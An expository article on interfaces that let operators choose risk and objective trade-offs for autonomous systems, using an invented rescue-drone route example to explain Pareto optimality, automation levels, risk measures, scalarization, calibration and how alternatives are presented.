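# Interfaces that let an operator choose between risks and objectives for an autonomous system

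## What the operator is offered and what a fixed default decides

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Selecting an action often involves a tradeoff, such as giving up some speed for more safety. Designers can settle that tradeoff before anyone uses the system, or they can leave part of it to the operator, the person who directs or supervises the system. To do that, they build an interface that shows the operator several courses of action and lets the operator state how much risk is acceptable or which goal matters more. The system then acts on the answer. Researchers have built and tested such interfaces mainly for robots and unmanned vehicles, but cars, medical devices, investment services and software agents raise the same design problem.

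### Five routes to one hiker

In the invented example used throughout these pages, a rescue drone has to carry medicine to an injured hiker. The hiker's chance of survival is 0.95 minus 0.01 for every minute of flight if the drone arrives, and 0.40 if it crashes. The planner, the software that works out routes, has found five possible routes.

| Route | Flight time (minutes) | Crash probability | Expected survival |
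|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8% | 81.4% |
| B | 16 | 3% | 77.8% |
| C | 25 | 0.5% | 69.9% |
| D | 22 | 4% | 71.7% |
| E | 23 | 2% | 71.4% |

Route B takes 16 minutes to fly, so the hiker's chance of survival if the drone arrives is 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79. The drone arrives with probability 0.97 and crashes with probability 0.03, and if it crashes the hiker's chance is 0.40. The hiker's overall chance of survival is therefore 0.97 × 0.79 + 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.7663 + 0.0120 = 0.7783, or 77.8%.

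An objective is a quantity that the system tries to raise or lower. The three in the table are flight time, crash probability and expected survival. Survival is also a welfare outcome, meaning a way the course of action helps or harms people. The survival figure already includes the harm that a crash does to the hiker, but crash probability has its own column because the drone may also fall on somebody, and the next patient will have no drone. If nobody cared about those other harms, route A would be best.

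There is a trade-off when improving one objective makes another worse. Moving from A to B cuts the crash probability from 8% to 3%, but it adds six minutes and lowers the hiker's chance of survival by 3.6 percentage points. Moving from D to B involves no trade-off, because B is faster, crashes less often and is better for the hiker. D is a dominated option, which means that another option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A, B, C and E are Pareto-optimal options (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), which means that no other available option dominates them. E crashes less often than B, though it may look worse overall.

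Striking D from the list doesn't require weighing the hiker's life against the loss of a drone, but it does depend on which objectives are counted. If B crossed a village and D crossed empty moorland, a planner that also counted the risk to people under the flight path would have to put D back.

### The answer inside a default

If the designers offer no choice, the drone follows a fixed default, which is a trade-off that they set in advance and the operator cannot change. If the default is "maximise expected survival", the drone takes route A. If it is "keep the crash probability to 5% at most, then maximise survival", the drone takes route B, and lowering that limit to 1% changes the route to C.

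Each of these rules answers the question of how bad a crash is, and for a designer who weighs the two harms directly one can work out the price. Compared with B, route A adds 0.0357 to the hiker's chance of survival and 0.05 to the chance of a crash. Dividing the one by the other gives about 0.71. So a designer who prefers A treats a crash, apart from its effect on the hiker, as less bad than 0.71 of a death. A designer who prefers C to B treats it as worse than about 3.2 deaths. Very possibly neither has ever thought in such terms. (The sum assumes a constant price for each unit of crash risk, which is how weights work and risk limits do not.)

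A fixed default can still be good. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes an airliner whose engine catches fire during take-off. Even if the sensors have detected the fire, the bell does not ring until the aircraft has climbed to a certain height, for example 400 feet, or a certain time, for example 25 seconds, has passed since it reached take-off decision speed. The designers had to weigh warning the crew early against not distracting them, and they made the same choice for every pilot. Letting pilots adjust the delay during the take-off run seems to offer no benefit.

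A system with an adjustable setting, meaning a weight, risk limit or mode that the operator can change, still depends on its designers' judgements. In *Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues present a screen on which an operator mixes the adverbs "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" like colours on a palette, and a map highlights the matching path for a robot. Before the operator touches anything, the map highlights a path that weights the three adverbs equally, which is itself a choice about how to trade them off. A less visible judgement is that, for simplicity, the researchers set the same penalty for being seen whether one enemy sees the robot or several do, so no mixture can express the view that three observers are worse than one. Similarly, the rescue drone's operator can choose freely among five routes but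 cannot change the 0.01 per minute.

### Picking, setting and approving

An operator can do three different things with an interface like this, and it helps to keep them apart.

The operator can pick one plan for a single flight, such as route B from a choice of A, B, C and E. Or the operator can set a preference that applies to every flight until somebody changes it, such as the best survival with a crash probability of at most 5%. The 5% is a risk limit, which is the operator's risk tolerance entered as a ceiling. Or the operator can approve or reject a single action, such as the drone's proposal to take route A.

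If fog closes route B before take-off, the operator who picked B has to choose again. The operator who set the 5% limit does not, because the rule now selects D, at 71.7%, which no remaining route dominates. The operator who only approves will receive a new proposal, but if the screen shows nothing else, approving it gives no assurance that it is the best route available. If that operator rejects A, the rejection doesn't indicate whether the risk, the time or something else was the problem.

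An operator who sets a preference in advance has to decide about flights nobody has yet seen. A limit that seemed sensible in the morning may rule out the one route the operator would have wanted in the afternoon. Picking a route each time avoids this problem but takes more effort. Shaikh and colleagues built their palette partly because operators may find it hard to compare paths on a crowded map.

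The debate over autonomous weapons often distinguishes a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to start it, as when a drone stays on its pad until the operator orders a launch. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself but a person can stop it, as when a drone takes off and the operator can call it back. Picking and approving both put the operator in the loop. A standing preference fits neither phrase well, because a limit set at the start of the shift determines the route whether or not the operator is watching the launch.

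### The scale of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew finer distinctions, proposing ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later writers mostly reproduce a condensed version. The table below paraphrases the one Sheridan published in 1992, as Inagaki gives it, and adds what the rescue drone would do at each level if its planner ranked route B first.

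| Level | What the computer does | The rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out the route alone |
| 2 | Lays out all the alternatives | Shows A, B, C, D and E |
| 3 | Cuts them down to a few | Shows A, B, C and E |
| 4 | Recommends one | Shows B |
| 5 | Acts on the recommendation if the person agrees | Flies B after a yes |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Flies B unless a no comes in time |
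| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards | Flies B and tells the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Flies B and answers if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its program calls for it | Flies B and may or may not tell the operator |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Flies B |

According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), at the lowest levels of the original scale, including level 1, the person does everything until the computer carries out the decision. So a drone that flies itself along a hand-drawn route still belongs near the bottom of the scale.

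The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most here. A planner can drop D without any information about how people value a crash, but it needs a rule for ranking B against A before it can recommend B. That rule is usually an objective function, a formula that combines the objectives into one score, with a weight for how much each objective counts. From level 4 upwards, then, either the designers have already decided the trade-off through a default or the operator has decided it through a setting.

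Inagaki places an expert system that lists several possible diagnoses, each with a degree of belief, at level 2 or 3, and one that displays only the most likely diagnosis at level 4. He also places the collision-avoidance system on airliners at level 4, because it issues a single instruction such as "climb". Pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and may disregard the instruction only when they are sure it is wrong. A single recommendation makes sense there because five seconds is too short to compare several escape routes. Short lists are common in less urgent work. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software that shares the work of visual data analysis with its user, and 20 of the 36 systems reviewed offered the user a few options. Far less of that literature explores systems that select and execute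 an action on their own.

Critics of the scale have mostly objected that one number covers too much. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, so that each part can have its own level. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* similarly separates monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. This division suits the rescue drone because the planner generates the routes, the operator selects one or sets the rule for selecting, and the autopilot flies it.

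*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes a more basic objection, that a single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one must mean less of the other. The paper proposes two separate axes and recommends aiming high on both. The drone, for example, is highly automated when it flies at level 7 under a risk limit the operator chose, but it is also, in an important respect, under the operator's control. It would still be at level 7 if the designers had chosen the limit, because the scale records who acts and who is told about it, but not who chose the trade-off behind the action.

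### Whether to ask at all

The first reason to ask the operator is that designers cannot foresee every situation. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) expected people to set the goals and determine the criteria while computers did the routine work. He explained that a conventional program requires somebody to foresee all the alternatives. The drone's designers could not foresee that a second patient would be waiting for the same drone this afternoon, or that a crowd would have gathered under route A, but the operator may know both. People also differ in what they value. Two conscientious operators with identical information might choose A and B, and the arithmetic does not show that either is mistaken. Where reasonable people disagree, a fixed default imposes one group's answer on everybody else, usually without telling them.

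However, asking the operator takes time, which in the example reduces the hiker's chances. An operator who deliberates for four minutes and then sends the drone by A leaves the hiker with a 77.7% chance, slightly worse than a default that launched at once by B. Questions also add to the operator's workload, which matters if the same person is watching several drones or talking to the hiker's family. Operators may misread a probability, move a slider the wrong way or answer hastily to clear the screen. They are also often not the people who bear the risk. Someone who accepts an 8% chance of a crash accepts it on behalf of whoever is underneath, who has had no say, so the designers or a regulator should arguably cap the risk that any single operator can accept.

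A further difficulty is the operator's condition when the question arrives. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do. In the same year, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why such jobs go badly. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The person must then monitor the machine and take over in an emergency, but the automation has undermined the ability to do either. Manual skill decays without use. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where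 little happens. Knowledge of the plant's current state also takes time to build up. Operators on manual plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, and someone called in suddenly has no such preparation.

Checking a computer's recommendations is hardly easier. The computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

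Bainbridge was writing about operators who take over from automation or check it, so applying her argument to an operator who states a preference is an inference. Part of the argument seems not to apply. She describes the computer's advantage as lying in decisions that can be fully specified, and how much a crash matters compared with a hiker's life can't be specified until a person decides it. An operator can judge an 8% chance of a crash too high without recomputing the 81.4%. The rest of her argument does seem to apply. To answer well, the operator has to know what lies under route A and who else needs the drone today, and that kind of knowledge fades while the drone flies for weeks on its default. Bainbridge's remedies were regular hands-on practice, or simulator time where that was impractical. She thought that the most successful automated systems, in which a person rarely has to step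 in, might require the greatest investment in training.

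## Computing the alternatives and their risks

Before an operator can choose between routes, a planner has to generate and evaluate them, and the designers have to decide what to measure. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, sort such measures into three types. Their example is a robot that delivers packages inside a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and not disturb people. Collisions are events, so the planner reports their expected number, such as 0.8. Travel time is a standard measurement with an accepted unit. Intrusiveness has no accepted unit, so the designers define a scale on which the robot is non-intrusive in public areas, somewhat intrusive in semi-private areas and very intrusive in private areas, and they assign a penalty to each level.

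An expected count is easy to misread as a probability. An expected 0.8 collisions could mean one collision in four runs out of five, or four collisions in one run out of five. (This problem doesn't arise for the rescue drone, because a crash ends the flight.) A made-up penalty scale is harder to fix. If the penalties were 0, 1 and 3, passing through three semi-private corridors would count as exactly as bad as passing through one private office, and the people in the building might well disagree. Sukkerd and colleagues accept that a sum of such penalties has no well-defined meaning, so they tell the user that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. But the planner still adds up the penalties to rank the routes, so the arbitrary scale still affects where the robot drives.

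This treatment loses the most information when the outcomes concern welfare. The 77.8% beside route B includes survival with or without the loss of a leg, and it leaves out pain. Combining several parties' welfare into one number loses more. In *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2025) plan the work of people and robots in a Portuguese vineyard. They score the workers' fatigue and the robots' battery use on the same scale from 1 to 5 and add the scores. Photographing leaves to identify a vine adds 5 to the total if a worker does it and 1 if a robot does. A total of 20 could therefore mean a robot that needs recharging or a worker who has done four of these jobs in the summer heat, and an operator who sees only the total cannot tell which.

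Composite scores can also leave out what their names suggest. Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, scored recorded moments of automated driving in Washington, D.C. for safety, efficiency and interaction. Their interaction score averages two measures of how smoothly the car accelerates and brakes, so it doesn't directly account for a pedestrian who had to wait. They found that only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal, and concluded that cars rarely do well on all three objectives at once. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the three scores had been independent random numbers, about 55 of the roughly 19,000 moments implied by those figures would have been Pareto-optimal. The moments also come from different traffic situations, so a car in a moment that was not Pareto-optimal may have had no better option.

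### Three measures of risk

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 runs along the same route. It arrives 10 minutes late on 90 of them, 30 minutes late on 8 and 60 minutes late on 2. There are at least three ways to express the risk of delay as a single number.

The expected loss is the average over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

E[L] = Σ pᵢLᵢ = 0.90 × 10 + 0.08 × 30 + 0.02 × 60 = 12.6 minutes.

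A chance constraint puts a ceiling on the probability of failure, once somebody has defined failure as a loss above some threshold ℓ:

P(L > ℓ) ≤ δ.

With the ceiling δ at 5%, the route passes if failure means a delay of more than 45 minutes, which happens in 2% of runs, but not if it means a delay of more than 20 minutes, which happens in 10%.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst share α of cases. For α = 5% these are the two runs with a delay of 60 minutes and three of the runs with a delay of 30, so the average is (2 × 60 + 3 × 30) / 5 = 42 minutes. Planners usually compute it in a form that does not require sorting the cases:

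CVaR = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α }.

Here the minimum is at c = 30, which gives 30 + (0.02 × 30) / 0.05 = 42 again.

The measures differ most when the rare cases get worse. If the two worst runs were 600 minutes late instead of 60, the mean would rise to 23.4 minutes and the worst-5% average to 258, but the probability of a delay above 45 minutes would still be 2%. A chance constraint is therefore a poor guard when disasters vary greatly in size, though it is probably the easiest of the three measures to explain to an operator. Conditional value at risk has a statistical weakness, because the estimate here depends on only five of the 100 runs. If one of the two 60-minute delays had been 30 minutes, the worst-5% average would have been 36 minutes instead of 42.

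For the rescue drone, the third measure can be the hiker's average chance of survival in the worst 5% of flights. On route B, 3% of flights crash, which leaves the hiker a 0.40 chance of survival. The other 2% in the worst 5% are flights that arrive normally, with a chance of 0.79. The average is (3 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.79) / 5 = 0.556.

| Route | Expected survival | Crash probability | Survival in the worst 5% of flights |
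|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.4% | 8% | 40.0% |
| B | 77.8% | 3% | 55.6% |
| C | 69.9% | 0.5% | 67.0% |
| D | 71.7% | 4% | 46.6% |
| E | 71.4% | 2% | 59.2% |

Route A is best on average and worst in the bad cases, and Route C is the reverse. The ranking in the last column depends on what the designers count as the loss. If they counted the hiker's death instead of the chance of survival after a crash or an arrival, the column would show the same value for every route, because at least 18.6% of flights on each route end in death and the worst 5% would therefore all be deaths.

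A risk limit also needs a scope, such as each step or the whole trajectory. *Explicit-risk-aware Path Planning with Reward Maximization* (Xiao, Dufek and Murphy, 2019) mentions planners that apply chance constraints at both levels. A low limit on each step can still allow a high total risk. For example, a flight with 20 legs and an independent 1% chance of a crash on each has about an 18% chance of crashing somewhere. Xiao and colleagues also point out that some risks can't be assigned to a single step. In their example, an aerial robot can follow a twisting path that stays far from obstacles or a straight one that passes close to them. Adding up the risk at each position makes the twisting path look safer, but leaves out the danger from its six turns.

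### Weights and limits

Once the planner has these measures, it can rank the routes with an objective function, or apply a risk limit and take the route with the best survival among those within the limit. For the drone, a simple objective function is expected survival minus λ times the crash probability, where λ is the weight given to a crash, worked out earlier. If the designers or the operator vary λ and the risk limit across their full ranges, the results for the routes are as follows.

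| Route chosen | Weight λ on a crash | Limit on crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | below 0.71 | 8% or more |
| B | 0.71 to 3.19 | 3% to just under 8% |
| E | never | 2% to just under 3% |
| C | above 3.19 | 0.5% to just under 2% |
| No route | never | below 0.5% |

A limit of 2% gives E, but no value of λ does, because E beats B only if λ is above 6.47 and beats C only if λ is below about 1.01. The first threshold is 6.47 because choosing E over B gives up 6.47 percentage points of survival to lower the crash probability by one point.

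On a plot of the routes with crash probability on the horizontal axis and survival on the vertical axis, choosing by weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, tilted according to λ, down from the top left until it touches a route. The sliding line can only touch the outer corners of the set, which are A, B and C. At a crash probability of 2%, the line from B to C is at a survival of 74.6%, but E is at 71.4%, so no value of λ selects E.

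Such dents occur in practice in robot planning. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) describes a motion-planning problem in which the planner never returns an intermediate trade-off, however the weights are tuned. In *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026), the plan that the weights fail to find is a path between obstacles for an indoor robot. An operator with a slider for λ would see the route jump from one extreme to the other and might reasonably conclude that no intermediate route existed.

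An operator who gives every unit of crash risk the same weight would never choose E, so they lose nothing if a weighted sum can't select it. An operator might prefer E if they tolerate risk up to 2% and very little beyond it, or if their employer forbids anything higher. Such limits seem common enough that an interface should let operators express them. However, a small change to a limit can have a large effect. Lowering it from 3% to 2.9% changes the selected route from B to E and reduces the hiker's chance of survival by 6.5 percentage points. A limit below 0.5% rules out every route, whereas a weighted sum always selects one.

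Both papers recommend a weighted maximum, also called Chebyshev scalarization, which can reach every Pareto-optimal option. The planner minimizes the largest weighted objective instead of the sum. Suppose the two objectives are the percentage points of survival lost compared with A and the crash probability in percentage points, with the second weighted five times as heavily. The larger weighted value is then 40 for A, 15 for B, 11.6 for C, 20 for D and 10.0 for E, so the planner chooses E. The 2023 paper reports that the method has had little use in robot motion planning, and the 2026 paper cites the computation it requires as a barrier. Another drawback for an operator is probably that the weight of five no longer means that avoiding one point of crash probability is worth losing five points of survival.

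An operator might want the lowest possible crash probability, with flight time used only to break ties. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that when routes vary continuously, no single score combining the objectives can recover the plan that this strict priority order selects.

Xiao and colleagues object to both weights and limits because someone has to set them by hand and the right values are unclear. They ask how to weigh better situational awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening) against the loss of the robot. Their planner instead maximises the ratio of reward to risk. This also fixes a trade-off, but less visibly. With survival as the reward and crash probability as the risk, the planner always sends the drone by C. It would choose a 50-minute route over C if that route had a 0.1% crash probability, even though the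 hiker would have a 45% chance of survival, because 45 / 0.1 is more than three times the ratio for C. The operator cannot correct this, since the ratio has no setting to change.

### Planners that return several plans

A third possibility is to postpone the trade-off until the planner has computed the Pareto-optimal set, and then let the operator choose from it. With five routes, the planner only has to remove D. But a real drone can fly along infinitely many paths, so the planner has to search for the good ones.

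Yi, Goodrich and Seppi (2015) presented *MORRF∗* (Multi-Objective Rapidly exploring Random Forest∗), an algorithm for robots that need short paths, low risk and as much information as possible. Like other sampling-based planners, it builds paths by connecting randomly chosen positions. Yi and colleagues proved that its paths approach the full Pareto-optimal set as the search continues. The guarantee is asymptotic, so a search stopped after ten seconds may miss better paths. The kinodynamic planner of 2026, which has a similar aim, keeps all the non-dominated trajectories in one search tree, so it doesn't need a new search for every combination of weights.

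The set of Pareto-optimal paths can become unmanageably large. On a map made of separate waypoints, it can grow exponentially with the size of the map, as *Multi-Objective Path-Based D∗ Lite* points out. If a route passes 20 forks, each with a fast branch and a safe branch, there are more than a million combinations, and possibly none of them dominates another. The method in *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) plans for several robots at once and finds every Pareto-optimal combination of objective values, but it needs to keep only one plan for each combination. Two routes with the same time and crash probability might differ in whether they cross a playground, and the operator would see only one of them.

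When a system must react to chance events, the planner chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. With several objectives, every policy has a separate expected value for each objective. According to *MO-Playground* (2026), the difficulty for complex robots is approximating the set of Pareto-optimal policies finely enough in a reasonable time.

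Sukkerd and colleagues use constrained Markov decision processes to find the few alternatives they need to explain the robot's choice. They begin with the plan that has the lowest weighted cost. For each objective, they require an improvement of a certain size and solve the problem again with the improved value as a ceiling. If the drone's planner starts from B and must lower the crash probability by at least 0.1 points, it finds E. If it must lower it by two points, it finds C. Too small a step can produce alternatives that hardly differ from the original plan, while too large a step can skip a reasonable compromise, so whether the operator sees E depends on the step the designers choose.

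The standard way to solve a constrained Markov decision process produces policies that sometimes choose actions at random. For the drone, under a 2% ceiling, such a policy would take B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The average crash probability would be exactly 2% and the average survival 74.6%, better than E's 71.4%. This mixture is the point on the line from B to C, and it is why E looks inferior when only averages matter. But an operator with one hiker to save flies the drone only once, and there is a 60% chance that it would take B, whose 3% crash probability exceeds the limit. Sukkerd and colleagues add constraints that force a single action in each state, partly because deterministic policies suit plans that a robot executes only once, and partly because they are simpler to describe.

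The vineyard planner of Vázquez and colleagues shows how much computation a Pareto set can require. The mission must have a success probability of at least 0.95, and the two objectives are to lower its cost and raise that probability. A conventional planner first assigns the tasks and movements as though nothing could fail. The software then accounts for each task's probability of failure and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the number of retries to allow. A model checker, which calculates exact probabilities from a formal model, computes each candidate's cost and probability of success.

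Each retry uses extra battery but makes the plan more likely to succeed. If a robot identifies a vine correctly with probability 0.97, its probability of identifying all three vines correctly without retries is 0.97³, or 91.3%, which is below the required 95%. Allowing one retry per vine raises the probability to 99.7%. One search of this kind produced 25 plans whose costs and success rates fell into five clusters, so an operator would have had about five distinct options to consider.

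Vázquez and colleagues compared this method with a full Markov decision process on four problems. On the full vineyard mission, with ten tasks, two workers and two robots, the full model ran out of memory, while the hybrid method took a little over two minutes and produced about 40 plans on average. On the two smallest problems the full model worked, and its plans dominated the hybrid ones. In one of these, the hybrid method's first stage gave all the work to a robot, while the full model also offered a plan that used a human worker, with a slightly higher chance of success and a higher cost. An operator using the hybrid planner would not have learned that sending a person was an option. The hybrid plans were labelled Pareto-optimal, but this was accurate only among the plans that remained after the first stage.

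*Risk-aware Path and Motion Planning for a Tethered Aerial Visual Assistant* (2020) criticizes Pareto methods because a person must still choose which plan the robot executes. This is a defect if the robot has to act without supervision, but the interfaces discussed here compute alternatives precisely so that an operator can make that choice. This works only if the operator has time to choose and the figures shown beside the plans are correct.

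### Checking that a displayed risk is true

A planner's estimate is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. About three in a hundred flights with a predicted crash probability of 3% should crash. Suppose the operator made a sound decision based on the planner's estimate for route B, but the true crash probability were 10%. Under a 5% limit, the drone would still take B, at twice the risk the operator meant to allow, and the hiker's chance would be 75.1% instead of 77.8%.

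Experience corrects such errors slowly. A route with a true crash probability of 3% gets through 100 flights without a crash about one time in 21, so 100 flights without a crash are barely enough evidence to rule out a 3% risk. Theoretical models are not an easy substitute for experience because, as Xiao and colleagues observe, the probabilities are hard to quantify convincingly for a real robot in a physical environment. Learned models readily supply confidence scores, but these may be wrong.

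One response is to leave the scores unchanged and use test data to decide how cautiously the system should treat them. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) does this for robots that have to guess what a person wants. In one task, a robot sorts household objects into bins after watching a person place a few. A carrot might belong with the vegetables or with the orange things. The robot gives each possible intention a confidence score and keeps those above a threshold. It acts if the remaining intentions all lead to the same action, and otherwise asks.

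The user limits how often the robot may leave the right action out of consideration, for example to 15% of tasks. The software tries settings of the threshold and one other parameter on 400 recorded scenarios and keeps the settings that pass a statistical test. With 99% confidence, these settings keep the error rate within the limit in new scenarios of the same kind. The user can also cap how often the robot asks for help. If both limits are strict, there may be no setting that satisfies both.

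In a simulation with two vehicles and five narrow hallways, the robot completed 86% of tasks and asked for help in 27%. An earlier method with the same error limit completed 87% but asked in 58%, and a robot that never asked completed 59%. When Lidard and colleagues substituted a better prediction model, the robot asked in only 4% of tasks at about the same success rate. In real sorting tasks, where a general vision-language model made the predictions, the robot asked in 87% of tasks even with an error limit of 25%. A robot with a poor predictor can thus stay within a risk limit, but the person then makes most of the decisions. The paper gives the overall reduction in requests for help as 5–30% in one place and 8–87% in another, so the individual results are a better guide. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, not its execution. In a sorting task with two robot arms, the robot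 planned correctly in 75% of cases and carried out the task in 67%.

Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, apply the same general idea to route choice and measure what is lost when the limit is stricter. They simulate two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, with weakened motors, extra loads or slippery feet. On each mission, the robot can take a direct route over three hazards, a mixed route with one hazard or a long, easy detour, or it can decline the mission. A route counts as feasible if the damaged robot's success rate on it is at least 70%.

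They compared several ways a learned model can inform the planner. A decision policy scores the three routes and the option of declining, much as a system might present one recommendation for approval. An outcome model predicts what would happen on each route. One version, called a capability contract, estimates the robot's chance of success on each kind of terrain and multiplies the chances along the route. In their illustration, the chances are 0.71 on stairs, 0.85 on boxes and 0.68 on rough ground, so the direct route has a 0.41 chance of success. The detour crosses six gentle slopes at 0.995 each, so its chance is 0.97.

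All the planners have a safety margin that makes them more cautious as it grows. To set it, Iqbal and Kumar use conformal risk control, a method that chooses the margin from test cases so that the expected loss stays under a target. The loss here is the share of missions on which the planner selects an infeasible route, and a declined mission counts as no loss. They try each margin on 100 calibration robots and take the smallest one that satisfies

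(L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₀₀ + 1) / 101 ≤ α,

where Lᵢ is the loss for robot i and α is the target. The extra 1 stands for the next robot, as if it were to go wrong on every mission. (For each margin they use the highest loss at that margin or any larger one, because a planner that switches routes can do worse as the margin grows.) At a target of 5% the hundred losses may add up to 4.05 at most. At 0.5% the condition cannot hold even if every loss is zero, and the planner would decline every mission. A target that strict needs at least 199 calibration robots, so the amount of test data limits how cautious a setting an interface can honestly offer.

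The table gives the percentage of missions that each planner declined.

| Target for infeasible choices | Go2, decision policy | Go2, capability contract | H1, decision policy | H1, capability contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 5.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 6.9 | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| 5% | 31.8 | 7.7 | 56.6 | 36.4 |
| 2% | 60.7 | 11.7 | 81.8 | 59.9 |

Without a target, the decision policy declines slightly fewer missions than the planner with predicted outcomes. As the target tightens, the policy does worse than the planner, because a cautious policy can only withdraw its preferred route, while the planner can switch to the detour. A second outcome model, which predicts the feasibility of whole routes, did about as well as the first at a 5% target, with 7.1% of missions declined on the Go2 and 34.9% on the H1.

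Iqbal and Kumar also trained decision policies with a fixed penalty for infeasible routes, which acts much like λ. A well-chosen penalty nearly closed the gap on the Go2, where the policy declined 8.2% of missions at the 5% target. But the best penalty was 0.3 for the 10% target, 1 for the 5% target and 10 for the 2% target, and the policy that did well at 5% declined 43.5% of missions at 2%. A penalty fixed in advance will therefore suit one risk tolerance and may work badly for others, whereas the outcome models need only a new margin when the target changes. The comparison is not quite complete, because none of the policies received the risk target as an input, and Iqbal and Kumar acknowledge that a policy trained to use it might also learn to switch routes.

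The predictions depend on knowing how the damage has changed the robot. Two fairly safe trial movements were enough to rank the hazardous terrains about as well as four attempts at every hazard. Those attempts caused about 16 to 18 falls per robot, while the two trial movements caused fewer than 0.1.

An operator who entered 5% could easily misunderstand it. The target applies to how often the robot chooses an infeasible route, as a share of all missions offered, including those it declines. It does not limit falls or failed missions, since a feasible route may still fail up to 30% of the time. At the 5% target, the decision policy on the H1 chose an infeasible route in 4.5% of all missions but accepted only 43.4% of all missions, so roughly one in ten accepted missions was on an infeasible route. For the capability contract, that share was about 6%.

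The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of calibration robots, and the rate on the H1 reached 5.8% in individual sets. It also assumes that new robots and missions resemble those used for calibration. A separate check makes the system decline a mission when a robot's trial movements look unfamiliar. On 80 more severely damaged Go2 robots, the planners kept infeasible choices below 5% on average, though the guarantee did not cover this result, and they declined between 45% and 61% of missions. All the robots were simulated, and Iqbal and Kumar assembled each route from separately recorded stretches of terrain, so nobody has yet tested the 5% limit on a physical robot walking a whole route.

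## Showing the alternatives so that an operator can compare them

Even when a planner's figures are accurate, the way it presents the routes can change which one the operator chooses. Designers have to decide how many routes to show, whether to recommend one, which consequences to list and how to express their probabilities.

### How many routes, and whether to recommend one

Once the planner has dropped D, the rescue drone's operator has four routes to compare. Larger problems can leave dozens of plans, many nearly identical, like the 25 vineyard plans that fell into five clusters. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, give a reason to leave out near copies. People usually look for an acceptable plan rather than the best one, so an operator who rejects a plan probably dislikes something about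 it, and a similar plan is likely to have the same fault.

Roth and Schulte's software helps a helicopter crew lend its three unmanned aircraft to units on the ground. When a unit asks for an aircraft, the software can list every feasible way to fit the request into the mission, unranked, list the best plan for each of the three aircraft, or propose a single plan that the crew can modify. Ten military helicopter pilots flew six short simulated missions, two with the full list, two with the single proposal and two with no help. There was no time to test the list of three. During each mission, they froze the simulation and asked the pilots to mark the three aircraft on an empty map and draw an area of uncertainty around each.

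| Average result | No help | Unranked alternatives | One proposed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, rated from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Response time (seconds) | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Error in the marked positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |
| Size of the area of uncertainty | 2.48 | 1.97 | 3.23 |

With ten pilots, none of these differences was statistically significant, so they are only suggestive. The proposal seems to have saved effort but somewhat reduced situation awareness. Roth and Schulte suspect that pilots remember decisions they work through but not ones they only confirm. Listing the alternatives cut response time by seven seconds compared with no help, and recommending one cut it by only about one second more. Some of the seven-second difference may be due to the manual controls, whose buttons were far apart. The hiker's chance of survival falls by one percentage point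 per minute, so saving seven seconds raises it by about 0.1 points.

A recommendation can also lead the operator to a wrong answer. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) distinguish four responses to advice: proper use (accepting right advice), disuse (overriding right advice), misuse (accepting wrong advice) and correct rejection (refusing wrong advice). Anything that only makes operators more likely to accept advice will raise both proper use and misuse, so an experiment that reports just one of them provides little evidence of how well operators decide.

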